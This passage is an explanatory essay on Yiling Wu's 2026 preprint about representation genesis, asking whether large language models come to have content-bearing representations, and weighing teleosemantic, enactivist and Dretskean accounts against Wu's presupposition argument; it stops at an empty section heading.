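# Representation genesis in large language models: whether it occurs and what would follow if it did not

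## What representation genesis means and why language models raise the question

Representation genesis is the change from a physical system that represents nothing to one whose states guide its behaviour by what they are about. It happened at some point between the early Earth, which had chemistry but no minds, and today, when some animals remember where they buried food. Philosophers have written at length about why a given mental state is about one thing rather than another, but much less about how a system comes to have such states at all. Yiling Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, named this the genesis problem and argued that five leading theories of mind all assume what they would need to explain.

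Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the reason to ask about representation genesis now. Every cognitive system that scientists studied before them, human or animal, had already made this change by the time anyone could examine the system, so theorists could leave the change unexamined. Wu, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, claims that language models are the first systems to reach high cognitive performance "without clearly undergoing" it, but does not claim to know that genesis failed to occur. The paper is a single-author preprint from March 2026, which Wu revised in April.

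### A map and its reader

A street map has the parts that any representation has. The paper and ink are the vehicle, the physical thing that bears the content. The content is what the map is about and what it shows to be the case, for instance that Mill Lane runs from the church to the river. A phone screen is a different vehicle that can bear the same content. A walker uses the map by its content, turning left at the church because the map shows the lane there. The map can also be wrong. If the council closed the lane last year, the map is wrong even though the ink hasn't changed, and a walker who follows it will reach a fence.

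A map, though, depends on a reader who treats the ink as streets. A state inside a brain or a computer has no outside reader, so if it represents anything, the rest of the system has to use it the way a walker uses a map.

Engineers use the word "representation" more loosely. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that in machine learning it covers any form in which a model encodes its data internally so that it can use them. Every working neural network has representations in this weak sense, so the genesis question is not about them. Landau and Keren accept this usage, but they object to drawing conclusions about what models represent from findings about encodings, such as the observation that the encodings of different large models become more similar.

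### Three levels

Wu distinguishes three levels that are often confused because they share one word. The lowest is natural information, which is reliable covariation. Smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings about the age of a tree, whether or not anybody looks. Claude Shannon's theory of communication provides a way to measure this information. The uncertainty of a variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), and the information that Y carries about X is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces that uncertainty. If a hillside burns on half of all days, and smoke rises on exactly those days, the smoke carries one bit about the fire. The measure is symmetric, so the fire also carries one bit about the smoke. Representation is not symmetric, since a town does not represent the map that represents it, so covariation alone cannot be representation.

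The next category is statistical encoding, a learned state that compresses regularities in data. A clear example is a word embedding, a list of numbers that a network assigns to a word so that words from similar contexts, such as "Tuesday" and "Thursday", get similar lists. Learning can produce such encodings in a system that represented nothing beforehand. Wu grants that many researchers call them representations and does not dispute the label.

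Wu is concerned with content-manipulable representation. A clear case is a person's memory of the way to the station, which she can consult at home, combine with the news that the bridge is shut, and discover on the way to be wrong. Wu insists that such a representation differs from a statistical encoding in how the system uses it, not in how complex it is. Even a very intricate encoding remains an encoding if the system's operations follow its position among other encodings, while a fairly simple state can be a representation if the system uses it for what it is about. For a language model, the genesis question is whether the process that produces its encodings also produces representations of this kind, or whether that would take something more.

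### Three marks, and their symptoms

A state counts as a content-manipulable representation only if it has three marks.

*Target-directedness* means that the state stands for something, either in the system's surroundings or among its own states. What it stands for is part of what makes it the state it is, so its physical properties are not enough to identify it. For example, two people's memories of the same station involve different arrangements of neurons but are still memories of the same place.

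*Content-sensitive use* means that how the system uses a state depends on what the state is about. Wu contrasts this with use that depends on the state's place in a "distributional or syntactic space", meaning which other states it resembles or which symbols it tends to follow.

The state can *misrepresent*, meaning that it can occur when the thing it stands for is absent, and that this counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, beyond any mismatch an outside observer might notice. The street map on its own lacks this mark, because a lane closure creates a problem for the walker but causes no failure within the map.

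Wu writes that the system's own organisation must have "recognized" the failure. On a weak reading, this means that the state has a function and has failed to perform it, while a strong reading requires the system to somehow register the failure. A simple animal's perceptual states might meet the weak requirement but not the strong one, so the choice of reading will matter a good deal when the candidate is a language model.

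Wu distinguishes the marks from three abilities that such states typically make possible: inference by rules, the recombination of parts into new wholes, and reasoning about hypothetical or counterfactual situations. These abilities are manifestations of the condition, not part of its definition. A model with content-manipulable representations may therefore still fail a logic puzzle, and a model that solves the puzzle may have done so without using such representations.

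The preprint is slightly inconsistent here. Its introduction describes content-manipulable representations as states that support "rule-governed inference and conceptual composition", which reads like a requirement, but its fuller definition treats both as symptoms. The fuller definition is the better one for assessing Wu's argument, because Wu's reply to an obvious objection depends on it. If inference and composition were requirements, Wu would be faulting theories of mind for not explaining something far more advanced than a first representation.

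### Five questions that are not this one

Several older problems sound like the genesis problem, and an example that Landau and Keren take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor helps to tell them apart. Suppose a certain pattern of activity occurs in a person's brain whenever she sees a dog. The content determination problem is to explain what makes the pattern about the dog rather than its other causes, such as the light bouncing off the dog or the image on her retina. Now suppose a horse sets off the same pattern on a dark evening. The normativity problem is to explain why she has mistaken the horse for a dog, rather than correctly detected a "dog or horse in bad light". The naturalization problem is to explain how a property like being about dogs fits into the world that physics and biology describe. The concept learning problem is to explain how someone who can already think about dogs acquires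 a concept she lacked, such as that of a gene.

In Wu's analysis all four begin with a system that already has content-manipulable representations. Genesis concerns how it got any.

Discussions of language models often raise the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. The problem is how a system's symbols connect to anything that is not a symbol. Someone who tries to learn an unknown language from a dictionary in that language finds only words defined by other words, never the things they refer to. Wu describes grounding as a vertical matter, of what the symbols rest on, and genesis as a horizontal one, of how a system goes from having no representational states to having some. A theory could solve the grounding problem without explaining genesis.

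The separation may not be so clean. Shea, in *Naturalising Representational Content*, treats the question of what makes something a representation and the question of what gives it its content as parts of one project. If both answers lie in a state's function, meaning what evolution or learning preserved it for, then explaining how the state got its function answers both questions, and genesis is not a further problem. Wu replies that theories of function assume, at the decisive step, a system that already uses its states as representations, and that any attempt to explain this earlier organisation makes the same assumption again.

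### How a language model is made

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function and passes the result to the next layer (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The model takes in a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability.

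The weights start out as random numbers, so an untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives the right next token a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was. The usual loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. This is about 10.8 for the untrained network, 0.7 when P is one half, and zero when P is 1. An algorithm works out how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Engineers repeat this across websites, books, articles and computer code that can run to trillions of words. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

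Most language models are transformers. A transformer starts with a list of numbers for each token, which is the same whatever sentence the token appears in, and revises the list layer by layer. Its attention mechanism adds information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" can come to include information from "class". The numbers the network computes for a given input are called its activations, and they are the natural candidates for vehicles of representation.

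In posttraining, engineers train the base model further on examples of prompts with good answers, then adjust it using people's rankings of its answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. In a further stage, they train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before answering.

A language model's pretraining objective cannot by itself settle whether the model represents anything. The loss is defined over tokens, not things like streets or dogs, but it doesn't follow that the model only predicts tokens and therefore represents nothing. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores posttraining, which optimises the model for other things, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete account of what the system came to do. Selection for reproductive success, for example, produced eyes. Rejecting the inference doesn't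 establish that a model does represent anything, and answering that question requires examining the trained network.

A language model starts as a network with random weights, which is about as good an example as one could find of a system that represents nothing. Engineers can pause its training, save a copy of the network and repeat the training, which nobody can do with the evolution of animals.

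### Looking inside: probes and interventions

Suppose a language model has to supply the verb after "The keys to the cabinet". The correct verb is "are" because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. One hypothesis is that the model represents the grammatical number of the subject. Millière and Buckner use this case to show how researchers would test that hypothesis.

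Researchers begin with a probe, a simple classifier. They run many sentences through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to sort them into singular and plural. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the activations carry information about number. In Wu's terms, this is only natural information. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating such models as human, likewise notes that decoding a feature does not show that the model uses it. Even a network with random weights carries some information about its input, because different sentences produce different activations. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and outside properties grows with model size.

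To find out whether the model uses the information about number, researchers change the activations to remove or reverse it, leave the rest alone as far as they can, and check how the verb changes. Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased number information from a model in this way, and its subject–verb agreement got worse. A more ambitious intervention moves states from one model into another. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on four openly available models, uses the distinction between vehicle and content to limit its causal claim. This caution is sound because a transplanted vehicle can affect the receiving model even if we don't know what, if anything, the vehicle is about.

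Researchers can run a more specific test when a model makes an error, such as giving a singular subject a plural verb. They can check whether the probe decodes "plural" from the activations, then shift the activations towards "singular" and see whether this corrects the verb. Millière and Buckner say that a correction would be defeasible evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. But that inference requires researchers to already have a theory of what the activation state is for, because otherwise they have shown only that the state caused the plural verb.

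On a plain reading of the definition, a language model that represented only grammatical facts about words, such as number, would have undergone representation genesis if its representations had all three of Wu's marks. The marks require a state that stands for some feature of the system's environment or of the system itself, and text is part of a language model's environment. Whether any of the model's states are about the world beyond text is a separate question.

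### What Wu claims about language models

Wu uses language models as what the preprint calls a diagnostic case. The argument about theories of mind does not depend on any conclusion about the models, and Wu says explicitly that the preprint does not try to prove that they lack content-manipulable representations. It gives two reasons to suspect that they do. First, they arose without anything like the perceptual, developmental or evolutionary processes that presumably gave animals their representations. Second, their performance is strong where the statistics of text favor the right answer and fragile elsewhere. The performance studies Wu cites date from 2023 and 2024, so they describe systems several generations old.

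Wu can defend the abstract's claim that nobody has clearly shown representation genesis to have taken place in language models, but not the stronger claim, implied in some passages, that it did not. In one, Wu writes that a system can achieve great competence with language "without having undergone representation genesis in the relevant sense", and gives language models as the example. In another, Wu contrasts them with "systems that have undergone genesis", as if it were settled that they had not. The abstract's claim is enough to motivate the question Wu raises and leaves open: if genesis did not occur, which cognitive capacities are affected, and why?

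### Three readings of "no genesis"

People who deny that genesis occurred in language models may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean that the model represents nothing, and that its states are only statistical encodings, however well it writes. Wu's suspicion is closest to this view, and some sceptics about meaning hold similar ones. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) compare a language model to an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable. They argue that nobody can learn meaning without the connection between language and the world, which training on text leaves out. Titus (2024) holds that sensitivity to statistical properties explains a model's behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does. But Bender and Koller's argument concerns the world outside language. Even if it succeeds, a model could still represent facts about sentences, so the argument does not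 show that the model represents nothing.

Or they may mean that the contents are inherited. A person who has only overheard a name can use it to refer to its bearer, even if most of what she believes about him is false, because a chain of earlier speakers connects her use of it to his naming. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), whose view Millière and Buckner set out, argue that a model's words could refer in the same way, provided that the model counts as part of the linguistic community. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) regard language models as a cultural technology whose output gets its meaning from the people who wrote the training text. On this view, representation began long ago in humans, and the models pass it on, as a printed timetable does. This account covers only the models' output, so their internal states could still represent nothing.

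Inheritance does not easily explain novelty. A model can draw a picture with typed characters and then coin a name for one part of it that nobody in the training text used for that thing. Lederman and Mahowald respond that if ascribing intentions to the model is the most workable way to explain such behaviour, then it has those intentions. This may solve the difficulty, but it credits the model with attitudes of its own, which goes well beyond inheritance.

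Finally, they may mean only that there was no single event. A model might come to represent gradually over the course of training, as Latin became French, with some states acquiring one mark of representation before another and no step at which the model crossed a line. Small transformers can develop abilities in stages. Yiwei Wu and colleagues (2025; a different Wu) trained one on short programs in which variables copy their values from one another, and its task was to find the value at the end of the chain. According to Millière and Buckner, the network went from shallow rules of thumb tied to particular content to a general method that worked for any variables and values. This is an example of a skill developing, and nobody has shown that representation begins the same way. But Yiling Wu defines genesis as a process and sets no limit on how long it may take. A researcher who found no moment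 of genesis in a training run would therefore have learned something about its pace, but would not yet have a reason to conclude that the finished model represents nothing.

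## The argument that existing theories cannot explain how representation begins

An explanation of genesis has to start with a system that represents nothing, however long genesis takes. Wu's central claim, the Representation Presupposition Thesis, is that when philosophers use one of the leading theories of mind to explain how representation first arose, they rely at some step on a concept that is only useful for describing a system that already represents. Wu makes this claim about five theories: the language of thought hypothesis, teleosemantics, predictive processing, enactivism and genetic phenomenology.

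Wu objects that these theories involve a kind of circularity, not that they are false or leave something unexplained, as every theory does. A historian might explain how towns get public libraries by describing how librarians from an older library come and set up the new one. This may be true of nearly every library in the country, but it doesn't explain the first. Wu calls this mistake vicious presupposition, and calls a concept that causes it in a theory of mind "cognition-side". Whether a concept is cognition-side depends on what is being explained. "Mental symbol" is cognition-side in an account of where the first mental symbols came from, but unobjectionable in an account of how an adult plans a journey.

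### From the thesis to the regress

Suppose a philosopher tries to explain how a system first acquired a representation R. If the thesis holds, her explanation relies on a cognition-side concept, so the system must already have had some other representational organisation, R\*. She must then explain R\*, and if she uses the same theories she will need a further R\*\*, and so on. She could say that R\* is innate, but that only moves the question from the animal to its ancestors. She could also give up on theories of mind and just describe the neurons. Wu replies that a description of physical states does not by itself explain why any of them count as representations, and that to explain this she would have to go back to the theories she had given up.

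Wu restates the argument in a partly formal way. EXP(E, S, R) means that E explains how S first acquires R. DEP(E, C) means that E uses the concept C to do explanatory work. REP(O) means that O, some feature of the system's organisation, belongs to the representational side of the change. The definition of a cognition-side concept is then:

Suppose E is an explanation of how a system S comes to have a representational feature R. CSIDE(E, C) holds if and only if E depends on C, and C can play its role in E only if S already has a representational feature O, other than R, that E's resources cannot derive from non-representational features.

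Wu argues that every explanation of how representation begins that stays within the five theories contains a cognition-side concept. In the regress, each explanation accounts for the feature that the previous one took for granted. Wu concludes that the last explanation still contains a cognition-side concept, however long the sequence is.

In this form, the regress clearly has no support independent of the thesis. Wu proves it by applying the thesis at every step, so a single explanation that escapes the thesis would stop it. The predicate REP also admits no degrees. If representation can develop gradually, as French did from Latin, each step back in a chain of explanations might require slightly less representational organisation, until a step required none. Wu mentions "proto-content" among the ideas that tend to bring in representation unnoticed, but none of the five case studies examines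 a theory in which representation develops gradually.

The final clause of the definition, about what E can derive, matters most. If a theory can derive O from ingredients that represent nothing, its use of O is not circular, because O is only an intermediate step in the explanation. Wu therefore has to show both that each theory needs some representational feature and that it cannot derive that feature.

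The regress implies two conditions on any adequate theory of genesis. Non-Presupposition forbids the theory from using any concept whose role in the explanation implies that the system had content-manipulable representations before the change. Transition Intelligibility requires the theory to describe the change itself, not just the system before and after, using only the permitted concepts and without making the result look arbitrary. Wu holds that none of the five theories currently meets Non-Presupposition and suggests, much more tentatively, that philosophers may have to ask whether they have the right categories for the task.

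### Language of thought, and Fodor's argument about learning

In 1975 Jerry Fodor revived the old idea that people think in an inner language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that the brain encodes the sentences of a formal language, as a row of electrical switches could, so the claim concerns structure rather than any particular medium. On this view, the thought that the dog is asleep has one part for the dog and another for being asleep, and thinking consists of computations on such structures. Wu argues that the theory presupposes representation from the start, since a system with mental symbols already represents.

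Fodor himself argued that learning could not supply the symbols. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, illustrate his reasoning with a standard laboratory task in which a participant sees shapes and must work out which are "daxes". If a dax is anything small or red, she might first guess that daxes are circles, drop that guess when she sees a red square labelled "dax", and eventually guess that daxes are things that are small or red. To test this last guess, she had to be able to think of things as small or red. She therefore already had the concept and learned only that "dax" goes with it.

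The same limit appears if the learner reasons with probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis h after some data d is P(h | d) = P(d | h)P(h) / P(d). If P(h) is zero, it stays at zero whatever the data are. The learner can therefore use evidence to adjust her confidence in the hypotheses she already has, but not to acquire a new one.

Fodor drew stronger conclusions from this over time. In 1975 he held that learning cannot increase what a mind is able to express. By 1981 he thought that nearly all concepts with one-word names, even CARBURETOR, are innate and that experience merely triggers them. In 2008 he extended the argument to compound concepts such as GREEN OR TRIANGULAR and concluded that no concept can be learned, but allowed that people might acquire concepts through a brain process that involves no reasoning.

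Wu uses Fodor's argument to show that the language of thought hypothesis cannot explain how representation begins. That seems right, but the argument covers only learners who test hypotheses. Rule and Piantadosi describe how it might extend to neural networks, because a network's architecture fixes in advance every combination of weights that training could reach. However, a combination that training could reach is not a hypothesis that the network already represents. Training can adjust a random network until it detects dogs, and the network never needs the concept of a dog to state a hypothesis. Fodor's argument therefore gives no reason to think that representation genesis could not occur in a language model during training, and Wu leaves that possibility open. Rule and Piantadosi themselves reject Fodor's conclusion, partly because they think having a concept is a matter of degree.

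### Predictive processing, enactivism and phenomenology

According to predictive processing, the brain predicts its sensory input from a model of the input's hidden causes, and corrects the model when a prediction fails. Suppose a man hears a rustle in a hedge. His model assigns a prior probability of 0.2 to a cat and 0.8 to the wind, and the probability of a rustle is 0.9 with a cat and 0.3 with wind. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a cat rises from 0.2 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43.

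Wu asks what makes 0.2 an expectation about cats. Mathematically, it is just a number attached to one state of the model. If it is an expectation about cats, the model already divides the world by content, and the theory has assumed what it was meant to explain. Appealing to a higher level of the model, which sets the priors of the level below, only raises the same question about the higher level. Wu grants that theorists who interpret the framework without representations avoid this objection, but says they are no longer addressing intentionality, the "aboutness" of mental states.

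This dilemma dismisses the non-representational reading too quickly. Under Non-Presupposition, a theory of genesis ought to start from a description without representations, and this reading would be a suitable first half of such a theory. It still lacks an account of how numbers in a model come to be about cats, but that makes it incomplete rather than circular.

Enactivists explain cognition as an organism's skilled engagement with its surroundings. The radical enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and argue that basic minds have no content. They named the "hard problem of content", which is to explain in purely natural-scientific terms how any state could represent the world as being a certain way and so be true or false. *The given and the hard problem of content* (Salis, 2022) reduces the problem to the claim that covariance does not constitute content. Tree rings covary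 with a tree's age, for example, but they never misrepresent it. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin argue that adding biological functions is still not enough, because a function sets a standard for successful activity and truth requires a further kind of standard.

Wu treats the hard problem as an admission by enactivists that they cannot explain the transition to content. But Hutto and Myin offer an explanation, which Wu does not discuss. They propose that content arose with certain shared human practices, of which language is the prime example, and that each child comes to have contentful thoughts by mastering them. They reject the objection that mastering a practice requires a mind and therefore content, because they deny that every mind has content. On their view, a creature can be directed at things in the world without representing them as being any particular way, and such a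 creature can learn the practices. Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, had already argued for giving up the assumption that all intentionality involves content.

This proposal is only a sketch, and some critics think that if the hard problem defeats other theories, it defeats this one too. Even so, it's a direct attempt to meet Non-Presupposition. Wu's method is to name the concept that brings in representation and the step at which it enters, but Wu names neither for enactivism. The preprint instead identifies a transition that enactivists find hard to explain, which is a different fault from presupposing it.

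Edmund Husserl's genetic phenomenology describes, from the first-person point of view, how experience builds up definite objects, as when we come to hear separate notes as a tune. Husserl starts from a consciousness already directed at something. Wu says explicitly that this is not a criticism, because Husserl was asking a different question. But that puts phenomenology in the category the preprint calls scope limitation, which it distinguishes from vicious presupposition.

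Wu puts a good deal of weight on the fact that five such different theories all start from a point where representation already exists. They disagree about nearly everything else, so a shared doctrine cannot be the reason. But Husserl never tried to explain how representation begins, and Wu says the language of thought hypothesis was not designed to explain it either, so it is hardly surprising that these two start where they do. Defenders of teleosemantics do try to explain how representation arises from things that represent nothing, so Wu's thesis depends largely on whether they fail.

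### The test case: "downstream use" in teleosemantics

Teleosemanticists hold that what a state represents depends on its function, in the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. In Ruth Millikan's version, a representation stands between a producer and a consumer. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves nearby, and the frog's motor system consumes the signal by flicking out the tongue. The motor system's function is to feed the frog. It succeeded in the past when the signal coincided with food, so the content of the signal is that food is there. If a dark pebble flies past and triggers the signal, the frog has misrepresented the pebble as food.

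Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation and that biological functions don't presuppose any. Wu argues that the presupposition comes in with the consumer. A state that varies with the environment has content only if the rest of the organism uses it in the right way, and Wu describes this as a system that already uses its states "as guiding representations". How organisms came to have such a system is then the question of how representation begins.

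That description goes beyond what the theory needs. Vervet monkeys respond to a leopard alarm by running into trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up and to a snake alarm by looking down. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau uses these responses to determine what the calls represent. On his account, each call is true in the circumstances in which the listeners' behaviour would help them survive. He describes the use of the call purely in terms of behaviour. Monkeys already have minds, so they can't show how representation began, but the same form of explanation applies to much simpler systems.

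A single-celled swimmer might have a pigment that changes shape in light, at first with no further effect. If a mutation then causes the altered pigment to slow the cell's tail, cells with the mutation will linger in sunlit water. If there is more food there, they will leave more descendants, and after many generations the link between pigment and tail will exist because it kept earlier cells near food. On a teleosemantic view, the altered pigment then has a function. It can also fail to perform that function, for example when a stray chemical alters the pigment in the dark and the cell lingers where there is no food.

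When the mutation first occurred, the "downstream use" of the pigment was one molecule slowing a tail. If that use does not count as representational, then REP(O) is false and the theory has presupposed nothing. If the use becomes representational by the end of the process, then the theory has derived representational use from chemistry, variation and reproduction, and the last clause of Wu's definition fails. To defend the charge, Wu would need an argument that no such derivation is possible. Wu claims that eligible organisms already have a content-using organisation, but gives no argument that this is true from the start of the process.

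Wu could answer that the tail responds to the pigment's shape and not to what the pigment is about, so the cell lacks content-sensitive use and does not represent in the required sense. This is a serious objection, and not a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Tyler Burge's influential complaint that teleosemantics is too liberal because it ascribes representations to systems that have none. But Burge's complaint is almost the opposite of Wu's. A theory that starts with chemistry and stops short of representation fails to explain genesis, but not because it assumed representation at the beginning.

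The dispute over the hard problem of content is also about whether a theory's starting materials are enough to produce content. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) defend Millikan against Hutto and Myin. They accept that covariation plus a function might not be enough for truth, but they argue that her theory does not work by adding the two together. The receiver's function fixes which state of affairs a signal must match for the receiver to succeed in the usual way, and the signal is false when it doesn't match. Mann and Pain also reject Hutto and Myin's demand that a theory of content explain how a mind can represent one object under different descriptions. Their reply makes falsehood possible, although a critic can still ask whether this kind of mismatch counts as falsehood. Neither side claims that Millikan's starting materials already include representations.

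Teleosemanticists accept a requirement close to Non-Presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a teleosemantic theory is circular if the functions it uses depend on anything intentional. It also says that a full theory must explain both what makes a state a representation and what gives it its content, though philosophers have spent more time on the second question. Wu presents teleosemantics as a theory of content alone, and cites a passage where Millikan says that the origin of the relevant architecture is beyond her scope. Wu also argues that Shea's theory requires a suitable architecture to already be in place. But Shea says that processes such as natural selection and learning help explain why systems with representations arise in nature.

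Transition Intelligibility is a better basis for Wu's objection. Someone can follow every step of the swimmer's history and still wonder why a pigment with that history should be about anything. Many teleosemanticists would answer that to be about something is to have such a history, much as to be water is to be H₂O, and that this identification has to be justified by what the theory explains. One may well doubt that it is, but that is a doubt about whether teleosemantics is true, which philosophers can debate with the concepts they already have.

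### Objections that Wu anticipates

The preprint doesn't seem to have received a published reply yet, but Wu considers several objections in advance. One is that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Wu answers that early geneticists could treat the gene as an unexplained unit of heredity because they were explaining patterns of inheritance, not genes. Using genetic replication to explain how the first replicator appeared would be circular. This distinction is sound, and it answers the objection for theories that start with mental symbols or with priors that already have content, but it doesn't count against a theory that starts with causes, variation and reproduction.

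Wu's argument is harder to make against mechanistic theories. Gualtiero Piccinini holds, roughly, that a sensory state represents something if whatever produces the state has the function of making it carry information about that thing, and if the state can guide behaviour accordingly. He explains functions as regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction. Wu calls the mechanistic approach the most promising available, but argues that mechanists can't explain why certain states count as representations without using some notion of representing. That notion, Wu argues, brings with it the idea of a system that already uses its states to represent.

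This reply rests on a confusion between the theorist's concepts and the system's capacities. To explain digestion, a physiologist has to say what digestion is, but she doesn't have to assume that the stomach was digesting before it had enzymes. The relevant processing can also be described without mentioning content. In *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, Coelho Mollo defines computation by mechanisms and their functions, and then uses it to help explain representation. The explanation would be circular if he defined computation as the manipulation of representations, as many philosophers do, so Wu would have to show where content enters Coelho Mollo's definition.

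A hybrid theory might succeed where each theory fails alone. Wu replies that combining theories doesn't help unless every component is free of cognition-side concepts. (The preprint says that each component must "satisfy" the cognition-side condition, which seems to be a slip for the reverse.) But Wu's formal definition concerns what can be derived from the resources of the whole explanation, and a hybrid has more resources than any of its parts. For example, a theory of selection may take the link between pigment and tail for granted, while a biochemist can explain how a mutation produced it. Wu adds that a successful hybrid would no longer be using the existing vocabulary in the relevant sense. This makes the thesis very hard to refute, though Wu elsewhere invites counterexamples.

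Critics might also say that Wu sets the target too high, faulting existing theories for not explaining something they were never meant to explain. Wu replies that inference and composition are only symptoms of representation, which answers the simplest form of the objection. But the reply works only if misrepresentation is read weakly, as a failure of function, which teleosemanticists do aim to explain. If the system must also register the failure, a frog that repeatedly snaps at pebbles might not meet the standard.

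The last objection is that biologists and psychologists already explain where representations come from. Young indigo buntings, for example, learn to navigate from the night sky. Rule and Piantadosi recount that birds raised under a false sky in a planetarium can end up permanently disoriented, and that birds with no view of the stars never learn to navigate by them. The psychologist Susan Carey takes this as a case in which learning produces a new representation. Wu replies that work like Carey's starts with innate representational systems and so doesn't explain their origin. This is a fair reply about development. Wu then extends it to evolution, on the grounds that "selected mechanism" is itself a cognition-side concept in this context. That extension depends on the treatment of teleosemantics and so lacks the same step.

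### Explaining genesis and detecting it

If Wu is right about all five theories, they cannot explain how anything came to represent things, human beings included. Since humans do represent things, the lack of an explanation cannot be evidence that a given system never began to represent anything. Similarly, doctors can tell a living patient from a dead one without a theory of how life began. Wu accepts this and bases the suspicion about language models on how they were made and how they perform, not on the regress.

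Detection still depends partly on theory, however. As with the plural verb, a researcher who calls an activation mistaken needs a theory of what it is for, and teleosemantics is the most developed one. Wu does not object to using teleosemantics to work out what a state represents in a system that already has representations. But it is unsettled whether a language model has any. A researcher who uses selected functions to find out is relying on teleosemantics to determine which states represent at all, which is more than Wu thinks it can do.

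## Accounts of how a system could start to represent

The philosopher Fred Dretske held theories of mind to a requirement like Non-Presupposition decades before Wu stated it. In his essay "If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works", he wrote that to understand thought is to know a recipe for it, and that nobody can "have a recipe for cake that lists a cake" among its ingredients. *Robot Intentionality III*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes the essay at length.

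Dretske starts with things like compasses. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality IV* explains that he thought a compass is already about magnetic north in a thin sense, because magnetic north causes the needle to point as it does. This thin aboutness is only natural information, which Wu allows a theory of genesis to start with, so Dretske isn't assuming the representation he is trying to explain. A needle that swings towards a nearby magnet now carries information about the magnet instead, so it hasn't made a mistake. Dretske still has to add whatever would make this a mistake.

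### Recruiting a reliable sign

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske adds learning. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, illustrates the idea with a cat called Zoey. A state of her brain occurs whenever she hears food falling into her dish. As a kitten, she sometimes happens to look in the dish after the sound and finds food. Her brain then connects the state to running to the dish, which Dretske calls recruitment. The state now controls her behaviour because it reliably accompanied the sound of food, and on his view this gives it the function of indicating that sound. If falling marbles set off the same state, it fails to perform its function, and Zoey misrepresents the sound of marbles as the sound of food.

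"Because" can refer here to either of two kinds of cause, which Dretske calls triggering and structuring causes. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause of the ring, and the work of the electrician who wired the button to a bell rather than a lamp is a structuring cause. Dretske thinks that what a state indicates is a structuring cause of behaviour, in that it helps to explain why the state sends Zoey to her dish rather than under the sofa.

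Wu's objection concerns the period in which the animal learns. Wu argues that a system must already have "the relevant causal-functional architecture" to acquire the function of responding to an indicator. The best reply is that no part of this architecture has to represent anything in order to work. Zoey needs a state that sounds can trigger, a body that moves, and a mechanism that strengthens whichever connections were active shortly before she ate. The charge of circularity therefore lacks support here, as it did for the single-celled swimmer.

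This reply is harder to apply to a real cat because her reward system evolved, and on a teleosemantic view the signal it produces when she eats may already represent food. If so, her learning explains only how an animal with some representations acquired another, and the first ones must have come from evolution. To explain genesis by learning alone, Dretske would need a simpler learner, whose reward mechanism strengthens connections without representing anything.

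*Naturalizing Semantics* also objects that Dretske's appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible. One reason to think so is that marbles poured when Zoey was a kitten would have set off the same state, so the state was always disposed to respond to marbles as well as food. Dretske can answer by appealing to recruitment. Only food rewarded the kitten, so only the link with food explains why her brain kept the connection.

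It is harder to say exactly what such a state is about. Dretske discusses ocean bacteria that swim towards magnetic north, which in northern waters takes them down and away from oxygen that would kill them. A magnet held nearby can lead them up to the surface even though their magnetic sensors are working properly, which raises the question of whether the sensors indicate north or oxygen. According to Richardson, Dretske answers that a state can be about the oxygen only if the organism has more than one way of detecting it. If the bacteria also had light sensors, neither magnetism nor light would be necessary for the response, and the oxygen would connect the two. A critic could still propose "magnetism or light" as the content, but this list is a poor candidate because an animal that learns by association keeps adding cues to it while avoiding the same thing. The argument gives definite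 content only to the states of creatures that can learn, so it would exclude those of the single-celled swimmer with the light-sensitive pigment.

In an objection close to Wu's, Lynne Rudder Baker argued that Dretske's account is circular because it explains a state's meaning by its recruitment and its recruitment by its meaning. A defender can reply that the state first covaries with the sound, that this covariation leads to its recruitment, and that recruitment then gives the state its function and therefore its meaning. Richardson thinks this reply concedes too much, because Dretske wanted to show that what an animal's states mean affects what it does, and on this reply covariation alone explains the behaviour. Richardson proposes instead that a state can acquire its function before it takes control of behaviour.

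The consequence that worries Richardson is not a problem for a theory of genesis, because such a theory should start with something other than meaning. But if past covariation fully explains what the state now does, a critic can still ask whether the system's use of the state is content-sensitive at all.

### A code that nobody agreed on

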